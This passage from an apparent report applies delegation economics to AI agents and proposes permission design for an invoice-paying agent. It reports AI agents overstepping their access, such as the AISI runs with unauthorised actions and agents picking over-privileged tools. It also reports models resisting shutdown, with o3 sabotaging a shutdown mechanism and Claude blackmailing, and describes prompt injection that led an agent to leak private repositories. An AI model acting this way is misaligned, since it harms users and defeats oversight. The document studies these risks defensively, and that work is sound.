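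Even that kind of discretion doesn't always lead to worse results. In Italy, buyers of public works could choose more freely whom to invite to bid when a contract fell below a threshold. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared contracts just above and below that threshold. With more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the observable results were no worse and may have been better. An auditor who saw only the list of winners couldn't tell whether a buyer who kept choosing the same builder was corrupt or had found one who finished on time.

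### People who keep authority at their own expense

Laboratory experiments suggest that people often keep decisions they would do better to hand over, whereas in all the models the centre gives up a decision whenever that improves the result. In Fehr, Herz and Wilkening's *The Lure of Authority* (2013), pairs of participants played a version of Aghion and Tirole's game for money. One participant in each pair started with the right to choose a project and could keep it or hand it over, and both then decided how much to spend on finding out which projects were good. Many kept the right when they would have earned more by giving it away. Those in control also put more effort into the search than was worthwhile, while many of their subordinates put in too little, even allowing for the chance of being overruled.

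*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value control for its own sake, apart from any dislike of risk or doubt that the other person would make an effort. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to promise before he would hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping control and delegating must have seemed equally attractive to him. Each choice amounted to a lottery over sums of money, so the experimenters later offered him the same two lotteries with no decision attached. If he cared only about money, he should have valued them equally. Most participants valued the lottery from delegating more, by about a sixth on average, which means they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

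Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) got a similar result with a simpler design in *The Control Premium*. Participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and on average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

The experiments used small stakes and student volunteers, which weakens their evidence. A regional director who delegates gains time for other work, which participants in the laboratory did not, so the pull to keep control could be weaker in a firm. But she may also lose status, which could make it stronger. At the very least, a chain deciding which choices head office should keep would be unwise to rely only on head office's opinion.

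Experiments also suggest that asking works better than the theory of cheap talk predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) gave one participant private information and a reason to exaggerate it to another. Reports became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But senders told the truth more often than was in their interest, and receivers believed them more than the model predicts. The standard example therefore probably overstates the losses from asking people who are somewhat honest. It is less clear how long a manager would stay that honest if head office cut his order every month.

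### When autonomy pays and how far the results carry over

In these studies, autonomy did best where the local agent replaced something bad, such as a slow monitor in Punjab or a random draw in Gujarat, and worst where the agent replaced something that already worked, such as an informative test in hiring or an open auction in Hungary. These differences in the alternative explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. A centre therefore can't tell from a manager's record alone whether he should have more freedom, because it also needs to know how the decisions would otherwise be made.

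It also matters whether anyone can judge the outcome later. The officers in Punjab bought goods with comparable prices, and the traders in Surat had meters on their chimneys. Nigeria's projects are the main exception, because autonomy is linked to better results there even though officials' work is hard to observe, but that is also the weakest evidence of cause and effect. It would be rash to treat the success of Punjab's reform as a reason to give more freedom to officials whose results nobody can measure.

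The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to other settings at all. The 9% saving depends on how slow Punjab's monitors were, and a firm that approves invoices in two days has little delay to remove. The direction of some effects should carry over better. In factories, tools for solving problems pushed decisions down to local agents, while tools for asking questions pulled them up to the centre, and nothing about factories makes that pattern especially likely there.

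These studies are also better evidence on whether to delegate than on how to set the limits. The Punjab study tested only one amount of cash, and the Italian and Hungarian studies measure effects only for contracts close to the thresholds. None of the studies randomly varied a cap to test whether the best cap is the one Holmström's theory predicts.

An organisation that makes many similar decisions can run that trial itself. Suppose the bookshop chain wants to compare a cap of 60 copies with one of 90, and the loss on an order typically varies by $30 around its average. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a $5 difference takes about 16 × (30/5)² = 576 orders under each cap. If every shop places 12 such orders a year, the chain needs 48 shops in each group for a year, and more if orders from the same shop tend to go wrong in the same way. A chain of 600 shops could easily do this,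 but a firm with five would have to rely on reconstructing its past decisions.

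## Deciding how much to entrust to an AI agent whose aims are uncertain

A chain that compares two caps on its shop managers' orders can assume that a manager who over-orders this year will probably do the same next year. The manager who lets an AI agent pay refunds can't assume the agent will be as predictable. He may not know whether it tends to pay too much or too little, or how it will handle a new kind of claim. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that Aghion and Tirole's model and Dessein's both assume the centre knows the agent's bias, an assumption they consider unrealistic for AI systems.

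If the centre is unsure of the agent's bias, the average bias is a poor guide to how much the centre will lose by delegating. Suppose that in the standard example the centre thinks there is a 90% chance that its AI agent has no bias and a 10% chance that b is 1, which would make the agent order 100 copies too many. The average bias is only 0.1, and with a known bias of 0.1 the centre would lose 0.01. But a 10% chance of losing 1 is an average loss of 0.1, which is more than the 0.083 the centre would lose by deciding alone. A cap of 100 copies, which an unbiased agent would never want to exceed, cuts the average loss to 0.033, and the best cap, about 76 copies, cuts it to 0.019. So when the centre doubts an agent's aims, it is often better to limit the agent than to do without it.

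### What changes when the local agent is an AI system

An employment contract can't cover every circumstance, so economists call it *incomplete*. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such contracts with the reward used to train an AI system, whose designer can't list everything that matters either. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. An employee would walk round the vase, although his contract doesn't mention vases, because he knows what his employer and the law expect of him. Hadfield and Koh conclude in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising.

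The gap between the reward and what the designer wanted has the same effect as b in the standard example, but its size depends on what the designer forgot. It can be zero in every case the designer tested and very large in another. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, since an agent running an online shop might make a profit by methods its owner would never have approved.

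Hadfield and Koh also cite doubts about whether language models have stable preferences. They describe a model that, after researchers trained it further to write code with security holes, recommended that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. The original model did not do this. A centre that has measured an agent's bias on refunds may therefore have learned little about its bias on supplier contracts, or about its bias after an update.

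Firms use pay to reduce a subordinate's bias and the threat of dismissal to deter disobedience. Kolt argues that neither is likely to work on an AI agent that has no use for money. A developer could train an agent to care about its own funds, but Kolt cites the objection that this would create a conflict of interest where none existed. He adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent at an unfamiliar task, which rewards cannot fix. An agent with no interests of its own may still serve the interests of the company that built it, for example by passing on a user's confidential messages to train the next model.

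AI agents can also do things that the centre can't. The refund agent can settle thousands of claims overnight, more than any manager could settle or even check. And copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once. If twenty shop managers misjudge the demand for a novel, some will order too many and others too few, but twenty copies of one AI system may all order too many. Hadfield and Koh warn that these shared errors don't cancel out across an economy.

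In the standard example only the local agent knows anything about θ, but here the user often knows part of it too. The refund agent has read the messages, while the manager may know that the customer is about to place a large order. Instructions rarely cover such facts. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, but doesn't say which platform to use or what kinds of deals the agent may make. The common law expects a human agent to infer what his principal reasonably wants, and sometimes obliges him to ask. An AI agent has to do the same.

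### Trusting an agent with every problem or only with some

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish *universal delegation*, in which the centre would hand the agent any decision, from *context-specific delegation*, in which it would hand over only particular kinds of decision.

Universal delegation requires more agreement than few people would have even with their own doctor or accountant. Even if both sides want the same things, the centre has to defer completely to the agent's expectations. Whenever it learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least $1,000, it must expect at least $1,000 too. Herrmann and colleagues extend this result, which comes from Dorst and colleagues, to agents with different aims. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, a centre that learned exactly what the agent believes and wants would have to agree with the agent's ranking of any two actions.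 Otherwise the centre might face a choice between just those two, and the agent would pick the one the centre ranks lower.

Context-specific delegation requires much less. Suppose Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first look into a second box, which tells him one value that Alice's box doesn't contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would open her box unless he had ruled out 8, because −5 and 3 average −1. Across the six equally likely combinations of what the box contains and what Bob rules out, Alice would get −5 once, 3 once, 8 twice and nothing twice. That averages 14/6, or about 2.33, so Bob's information is worth 1/3 to her.

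But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher than Alice's or 3 lower, with equal probability. If it is 4 higher, he always opens the box, and Alice gets 2, the same as she would get without him. If it is 3 lower, he opens the box only after ruling out −5, and she gets 11/6. Her average is 23/12, or about 1.92. Bob's misalignment takes away 5/12, more than the 1/3 that his information adds, so Alice should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their published gap is too wide because their figure for Bob's gains is lower than the sum of the entries in their table.

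A smaller misalignment would not have hurt Alice. If Bob's bias (his extra payoff from opening the box) were between −1.5 and 1, he would open it exactly when Alice would if she had his information. She would only need to know that his bias fell within that range. But only a bias of zero is safe for every box. With a bias of 0.5, Bob would open a box that he knew had a payoff of −0.2 for Alice.

The manager of the refund agent can apply the same test. He can list plausible biases, such as a wish to please customers or a habit of refusing anything unusual, and ask whether any of them would change the decision on a given kind of claim. If the agent would, whichever of these biases it had, refund a parcel that the courier reports as lost, he can delegate those claims. Claims that depend on whether a customer is telling the truth are riskier to delegate, because a small bias could tip the decision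 either way.

Limiting the range of problems also lets a centre delegate to some agents with mistaken beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when there will be none. A centre that knows only that there is a 50% chance of rain should let this agent accept or refuse any bet on rain. Because the agent is underconfident, it will turn down some bets that the centre would have taken had it known whether it would rain, but on average the agent never does worse than the centre would alone.

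The options open to an agent can matter more than what it knows. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 on average by herself and would get 1.90 by delegating to Bob, so she would gain even if he charged her a fee of 1. Wider access can also do great harm. If Bob could also come across a sixth box that is sure to lose 20, and would open it for reasons of his own, Alice's average from delegating would fall to −1.75. The centre can often give an AI agent the equivalent of the two better boxes without the sixth, because it decides which tools and accounts the agent can use.

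All these calculations need probabilities for what the agent believes and wants. When a firm has to infer an agent's aims, Herrmann and colleagues point to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. For low-stakes decisions that recur often, the centre can learn from results which kinds to hand over. Herrmann and colleagues warn that learning this way becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

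### Limiting what the AI system is told

A centre that can't judge an AI system's aims can still control what the system knows. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a hospital that knows a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats successfully, loses 1 for each it treats unsuccessfully, and gets nothing for those it leaves untreated. If it knows nothing more, it treats nobody, because treating everybody would lose an average of 0.2 per patient.

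The hospital now shows an AI system a further attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The hospital doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment, so it asks the system and treats each group if the system reports that at least half of its patients would benefit. In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this truthfully, so the hospital treats them and gains 0.4 per patient.

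In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative but the system is hostile. It reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The hospital can't detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches its records. The hospital therefore treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

The hospital can reduce this risk by revealing less. Suppose it knows that only 25% of patients need treatment, and it shows the system an attribute that marks 1% of all patients. A hostile system can get that 1% treated wrongly, but not the other 99%. To have the others treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 49.5% of all patients, which the hospital knows is too high. The hospital can therefore lose at most 0.01 per patient, and it can gain at most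 the same amount.

This protection weakens as the share of patients who need treatment approaches half. If 50% need it, the hospital can no longer use its records to rule out the lie that half of the 99% do. If 40% need it, the lie becomes possible once the attribute marks 20% of patients, because half of the remaining 80% is 40% of all patients. The hospital then has three sensible policies. It can reveal the full attribute, with a best case of 0.4 and a worst case of −0.6; reveal one that marks just under 20% of patients, with a best case of almost 0.2 and a worst case of about −0.2; or reveal nothing and get 0.

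In Fudenberg and Liang's approach, the centre's choice depends on how much weight it puts on the worst case, which one can read as the probability that the system is hostile. In the 40% example, the hospital should reveal the full attribute if this weight is below 1/3, the smaller one if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if it is above 1/2. A hospital that thinks there is a 10% chance of hostility would expect 0.30 from the full attribute and 0.16 from the smaller one. If it thinks the chance is 40%, it would expect 0 from the full attribute and 0.04 from the smaller one.

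A hospital with several groups of patients should start by restricting the attribute in the groups where the share needing treatment is further from half. Fudenberg and Liang consider one group in which 65% need treatment and another in which 52% do. By their formula, the hospital should hold back information about the first group once the weight on the worst case passes 12.5%, but about the second only once that weight passes roughly 48%. In the second group, a safe attribute could mark at most 4% of patients, so restricting the attribute there gives up almost all of the benefit.

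The method suits a centre that fears deliberate deception, but it exaggerates the danger from ordinary misalignment. A system that slightly favours its maker's products isn't trying to do as much harm as it can. The method also requires the centre to know the base rates and to control what the system can infer. An agent that reads customers' emails picks up hundreds of attributes, and nobody has chosen how many people have each one. Fudenberg and Liang's system only gives advice, and it is restrained because the hospital can check its report against the records before acting. An agent that pays refunds directly doesn't have to submit a plausible report first.

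### When an agent gains by letting people stop it

The hospital treats the AI system as a possible enemy. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) starts instead from a robot that aims to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. If the action is worth U to the human, acting at once gives the average of U. Waiting for the human's decision gives the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, because the human stops the harmful actions and allows the rest. So waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

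Suppose the refund agent estimates a 70% chance that a generous refund would earn the company $50 in goodwill and a 30% chance that it would lose $80. Paying at once is worth $11 on average. If the manager knows which outcome would occur, referring the claim to him is worth $35 on average, because he approves only the good refunds. The agent gains $24 by deferring, so it has no reason to bypass his veto.

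The gain from asking shrinks if the manager makes mistakes or the agent becomes more confident. With the same figures, the agent does better to ask only if the manager is wrong less than 41% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure the refund is good, that limit falls to 8%. An agent that is completely certain has nothing to learn from asking, and will override a manager who makes any mistakes. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous even in an agent with the right general aim.

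For similar reasons, Kolt suggests that developers should train "humble" agents, which would be more likely to ask what their users want. But a centre can't assume that the agent it has bought meets this goal. Hadfield and Koh report tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Those tests put models in unusual situations, but they show that a capable model isn't necessarily deferential.

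The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may then do best to avoid being switched off, even if it has exactly the same aims as the human and the human is perfectly rational.

For example, an agent buys spare parts for a shop's till. The agent knows whether the supplier has the old or the new type of part, and the manager knows whether his till is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. A matching part is worth 3. An old part for a new till is useless and loses 5, while a new part for an old till needs only a cheap adapter and loses 1. The manager can block a purchase, but he can't tell from the agent's request which type of part it has found.

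If the agent always asks, the manager approves when his till is old, because the purchase is then worth 1 on average, and refuses when his till is new. The average result is 0.5. The two of them do better if the agent buys new parts without asking and asks only about old ones. The manager then knows that any request is for an old part, so he approves it only if his till is old, and the average rises to 1.25. But in one case out of four, the agent buys a part that the manager would have refused if he had known everything. So an agent that acts without asking isn't necessarily misaligned, which makes it harder for the centre to judge an agent's aims from its behaviour.

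A request form that let the agent name the part would solve this problem, because the agent would then ask every time and the average would be 1.5. More communication never lowers the shared payoff in this kind of game, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the best agent defer less often. A centre that wants to keep the final say should therefore not assume that every extra message from the agent will strengthen the centre's control.

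### How well people judge an AI system's aims

Each of these methods relies on an estimate of how well the agent's aims match the centre's. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how accurate such estimates are. In January 2025 they paid 300 people in the United States to make nine choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose if a user asked it to make the same decisions on the user's behalf, and they earned a bonus for close predictions. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

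People expected GPT-4o to behave much more like a person than it did. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a gamble, they staked 32 tokens out of 100 and predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36, but it staked 12. The study by He and colleagues scored the accuracy of these predictions on a scale where 0 means the average prediction equalled the average human choice and 1 means it equalled GPT-4o's choice. The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

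The participants also expected the system to share their personal tastes. If one participant gave away ten more tokens than another, their prediction of how much GPT-4o would give was, on average, about 3.5 tokens higher. In a second experiment, people projected their own choices onto other people to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Participants who used AI systems more often were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

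The stakes were small, participants got no feedback, and GPT-4o had to answer without first reasoning through the problem. The gap may well be a different size for current models. He and colleagues expect people's projection of their own tastes to last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about one system.

They also use a model to show how such errors lead people to delegate too much. Suppose a user who acts without studying a problem loses 1 on average, and an AI system with a bias of b would lose him b². A user with an accuracy score of 0.2, at the upper end of the scale, thinks the bias is only 0.2b. If b is 6, he expects to lose 1.44 by delegating, so he doesn't. If a better-aligned system then brings b down to 4, he expects to lose only 0.64, so he delegates if he counts the effort of studying the problem himself as a greater loss than that. He actually loses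 16. He is far worse off with the new system because the improvement was enough to make him delegate but much too small to make delegating worthwhile.

In the laboratory experiments described in the previous section, people kept decisions they would have done better to hand over. Overestimating how closely an agent's aims match their own can lead people to hand over too much, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A manager might keep decisions about lost parcels, which the agent would handle well, because he enjoys being in charge, and then hand over goodwill payments because he imagines that the agent is as generous as he is. Before relying on this impression, he could write down what he expects the agent to do with fifty past claims and compare this with what it does.

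### What a cautious and an optimistic centre should do

| Approach | Advice to a cautious centre | Advice to an optimistic centre |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which problems to delegate (Herrmann and colleagues) | Delegate only where no plausible bias would change the choice, and remove the worst options from the agent's reach. | Delegate wherever the agent's knowledge and reach are worth more than its expected bias costs, but still not every problem. |
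| Choosing what to reveal (Fudenberg and Liang) | Reveal nothing, or only attributes that mark a small share of cases. | Reveal everything that might help. |
| Relying on the agent to defer (the off-switch games) | Make sure that people can stop the agent whether or not it would choose to let them. | Let the agent decide when to ask, and give it reason to doubt its own judgement. |
| Correcting one's own impression (He and colleagues) | Check whether the caution comes from evidence or from a wish to stay in control. | Assume that the agent is less like oneself than it seems, and compare predictions with its actual choices. |

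The table's two rows conflict most over how much information to give the agent. An agent that shares the centre's aims does better the more it knows, while a hostile one can do more harm the more it knows. A centre that is unsure which kind it has can't follow both rows, so it has to judge how likely hostility is. Most commercial agents seem much more likely to be biased or incompetent than to lie as harmfully as possible, so the first row is the better guide for them. Fudenberg and Liang's approach is more useful where a single bad decision would be disastrous, or where an outsider might have taken control of the agent.

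Giving the human side better information helps in either case. In the spare-parts example, a manager who could see which part the supplier had in stock would never need to be bypassed. In the hospital, suppose the records showed that 10% of one half of the patients need treatment and 70% of the other half do. The overall rate would still be 40%, but a hostile system would have far less room to lie. If the hospital revealed an equally informative attribute in each half, the best case would still be 0.4 per patient, and the worst case would improve from −0.6 to 0. Even without an AI system, the hospital would gain 0.2 per patient by treating the second half. A centre that can't tell whether to trust an agent may therefore do better to spend money on its own records first.

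## Writing the permissions of an AI agent

Once a firm has decided which problems to give an AI agent, it has to turn that decision into settings that software can enforce. A new clerk paying suppliers knows he shouldn't read the personnel files even if the cabinet is open, but an AI agent may not know this. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for an industry group, warn that without explicit controls an automated system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

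Suppose the bookshop chain wants an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Head office can set out the job in the same way as its order for the new novel. The purpose is to keep suppliers willing to sell to the chain on credit. The required result is that the chain pays every genuine invoice once, in full and on time. The agent chooses the means, such as which invoices to read first and what to compare them with. The limits take longer to write because they must cover things nobody would think to tell a clerk.

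### Least privilege

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, which says that a program or user should have only the access the job requires. The principle suits AI agents because it can be applied without knowing an agent's bias. Removing a permission that the job never requires doesn't hinder the agent's work if its aims are good, and prevents harm if they aren't.

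Few organisations follow the principle closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Excess access tends to last because people rarely notice unused permissions.

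Their main example is a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that project alone. The extra access is a risk because the assistant also reads text written by strangers. In one reported case, a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to publish the contents of its user's private projects.

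Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The invoice agent is vulnerable to the same trick, since anyone can email the chain an invoice that contains instructions for the agent.

### Where to set the limits

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that checking an agent's login when it starts work is not enough, because the login identifies the agent but doesn't show whether a particular payment belongs to its task. They recommend that software outside the agent check every use of a tool, including the operation, its target, the details the agent has filled in, and the time, so that a firm can set limits at several levels.

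The broadest limit is on which tools the agent sees. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery records and to make payments, but it doesn't need a general email account or a command line. Removing a tool helps only if no other tool can produce the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and determines which of them three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. One agent, OpenCode, has a "Plan" setting that restricts its main agent from editing files with the usual tool. But the agent keeps its command line, which can also edit files, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as under the ordinary "Build" setting. Google's Gemini CLI has a "Plan" setting that does remove the command line, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A firm should therefore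 start from the outcomes it wants to prevent and look for every tool that could produce them.

An agent with suitable tools may still use a stronger one than the step requires. For example, it might open the payment tool to check whether the chain has already paid an invoice, when it only needs to read the payment records. Ordinary software can do some steps without an AI agent, such as comparing the total on an invoice with the total on the order.

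Permission to "make payments" is also too broad unless it limits recipients and amounts. The payment tool could accept only a supplier number and an invoice number, and take the bank account from the chain's own records. Even if a fraudster persuaded the agent to pay a different account, the agent would have nowhere to enter it.

Permissions should also limit the data a tool returns. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests permissions as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a database. When the invoice agent looks up one order, it shouldn't receive every contract with that supplier. The firm needs to set this limit beforehand, because what an agent has read stays in its working memory after the firm withdraws access.

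Finally, the agent may pass part of its work to another agent. If a second agent reads the text of scanned invoices, it should have access to those scans but not to payments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an agent may use a permission properly without being a good judge of who else should have it, so the firm may also need to limit which permissions the agent can pass on.

A second agent may not act as a check on the first. Chen and colleagues found that the extra agents coding systems create can often do alone whatever the original could. In their banking example, one employee can request a payment and another can only approve it, so neither can pay a client alone. If two agents could each make payments alone, the second would add another place where a payment could go wrong without checking the first.

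### Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

Head office doesn't have time to review every action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes sorting actions by how serious a failure would be, whether the action can be undone, and how easily someone can check the result. Changes to an email, for example, can be undone until it is sent. An agent can have standing permission for routine actions that are reversible and do little harm. For serious ones, it should get access only for the task in hand, and in some cases only after a person agrees. The paper doesn't test this scheme.

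These qualities don't always go together. A $40 payment is hard to reverse but matters little. Sending the chain's list of suppliers and prices to a competitor costs no money, but nobody can take the list back. A firm can also make an action easier to reverse. If the agent schedules a payment for the following evening instead of sending it at once, a clerk who spots a mistake during the day can cancel the payment.

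How easily a task can be checked also matters. The order and the delivery record show whether the chain owes money for 200 copies of a novel, but there is no delivery record for a lawyer's 30 hours of advice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing such a task until somebody can check each part. The agent could check the arithmetic and hourly rate on the lawyer's invoice, while the manager who asked for the advice decides whether 30 hours is believable.

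### A permission set for the invoice agent

An *allow-list* names what an agent may do and rules out everything else. It is a delegation set in Holmström's sense, and a spending limit is a cap. But the formula for the best cap doesn't apply directly to spending limits. A shop manager who wants 100 copies under a cap of 90 orders 90, but an agent can't settle a $2,000 invoice by paying $1,500, so an invoice above the limit has to go to a person. So the best limit depends on what that person's time costs.

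Suppose the agent wrongly pays one invoice in 100, whatever the size, and the chain recovers half of the money. Each dollar that the agent pays unchecked then loses half a cent on average. A clerk who checks an invoice takes six minutes, which costs $6, and catches four mistakes out of five. Checking therefore saves 0.4 cents for each dollar on the invoice, and is worthwhile above

$6/0.004 = $1,500.

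If the agent's error rate fell to one in 400, the limit could rise to $6,000. The calculation assumes that mistakes are no more common just below the limit than elsewhere. But a fraudster who knew the limit would send invoices for $1,490, much as Hungarian agencies valued contracts just under the threshold for an auction. The chain should keep the exact limit private and also check some invoices below it.

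It also needs a limit on total spending. An agent that can pay up to $1,500 at a time could pay 2,000 false invoices overnight and lose $3 million without breaking the rule. If the chain's small invoices rarely come to more than $25,000 a day, a daily limit of $30,000 would seldom block genuine payments. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined use as one of the main unsolved problems in this field. Several agents may each stay within their own limits but together exceed the total, so the chain should track the total in the payment system they all use.

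| Permission | Action | Reason | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | Read new invoices and the matching orders and delivery records. | The agent can't compare them otherwise, and reading them changes nothing. | End of the quarter, unless head office renews it |
| Freely | Draft a payment or mark an invoice as doubtful. | A clerk can delete either in seconds. | End of the quarter, unless head office renews it |
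| Within a limit | Schedule payment of a matching invoice for up to $1,500, within $30,000 a day, to the account on record. | Checking these would cost more than it saved, and a clerk can cancel them until the next evening. | End of each working day |
| Within a limit | Read the contract with one supplier whose invoice doesn't match. | The contract may explain the difference, but the agent has no use for the others. | One hour |
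| Only after approval | Pay a larger invoice, or one that doesn't match. | A mistake costs more than a clerk's time, or the records can't settle the question. | After that payment, or after 24 hours |
| Only after approval | Add a new supplier. | Every later payment to that supplier relies on this step. | After that one addition |
| Never | Change a supplier's bank account, delete payment records or alter these permissions. | One false change could redirect many payments, hide them or remove the limits. | None; the ban stays until head office rewrites the set |

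Even this set of permissions is dangerous in combination, because it lets one agent read text from strangers, see confidential contracts and move money. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, under which no agent should handle untrusted text, hold sensitive data and be able to change things outside, all in one session. To comply, the chain could have one agent read each invoice and fill in the supplier number, order number, amount and due date. Ordinary software would check that each entry has the right form and matches the order, and a separate program would pay. An instruction hidden in an invoice couldn't get through those four fields. A false amount still could, but the order would limit its size.

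The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out its guidance on these questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for a project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, and was open for comment until 2 April. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, encouraged developers to tell NIST how they apply least privilege to agents that behave unpredictably. In August, two NIST staff members advised giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and access that fits the business task, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's account of their post. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login instead, the records would list payments she never saw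 as hers.

### What agents do with access they don't need

A firm might try to avoid this trouble by giving an agent broad tools and telling it to use the narrowest one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make that choice in 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. All six tools could do the job, but three had more access than it needed. The narrower tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to access, such as a lost connection. An agent failed the test if it used a broader tool while it still had a suitable narrower one to try.

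Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did worst at 65%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In business tasks, the closest to handling invoices, failure rates ranged from 0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen3-8B. The risk of failure therefore depends heavily on the model, and newer models may do better than any of these.

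Failed connections made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool straight away in only five scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one narrower tool and in 35 more after trying two. An employee might similarly use a colleague's administrator password if two systems were down. Instructions to prefer narrower tools helped less once tools began to fail, though further training on such choices reduced the problem substantially. The invoice agent shouldn't have a broader payment tool to fall back on. If its usual tool fails, it should leave the invoice unpaid and report the fault.

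The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a gap of this kind in its own permissions in July 2026. It ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents used that access to take a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

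The agents used access that AISI had given them, but for purposes it had not foreseen. They did not break out of their test environment, and nobody had specifically told them to use the access only for downloads. Faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge look impossible by the intended route, but agents also exceeded their authority in some runs with sound instructions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

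A short trial could easily have missed the gap, because nothing of the kind happened in 112 of the 122 runs. If each run had an independent 8% chance of trouble, somebody who ran the set-up five times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. The chain would face the same question if it wanted the invoice agent to look up suppliers' addresses online. It should let the agent read only a few named sites, because open access would also let it send data anywhere.

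### What products let users set

A user of a commercial AI agent often can't write a permission set as detailed as the one for invoices. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

| Product | How the user controls access | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each permission can be "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. |
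| Claude Cowork | The user grants access to folders during a session. | The app offered no way to withdraw it, and old sessions kept it when the user reopened them. |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user approves each action that needs permission. | The user couldn't give approval in advance. |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The user has no permission settings for its remote browser. | The agent opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission. |
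| Codex | The user approves actions or turns on an automatic reviewer. | The reviewer was off by default and covered every tool in the session. |

Michael and Roesner could see only how the five products behaved, and the products may have changed since. The settings they describe apply to whole tools, folders or sessions, so the chain would have to build a rule such as "up to $1,500 to a known supplier" into its payment system. Academic designs are often more precise, but only six of the 21 that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

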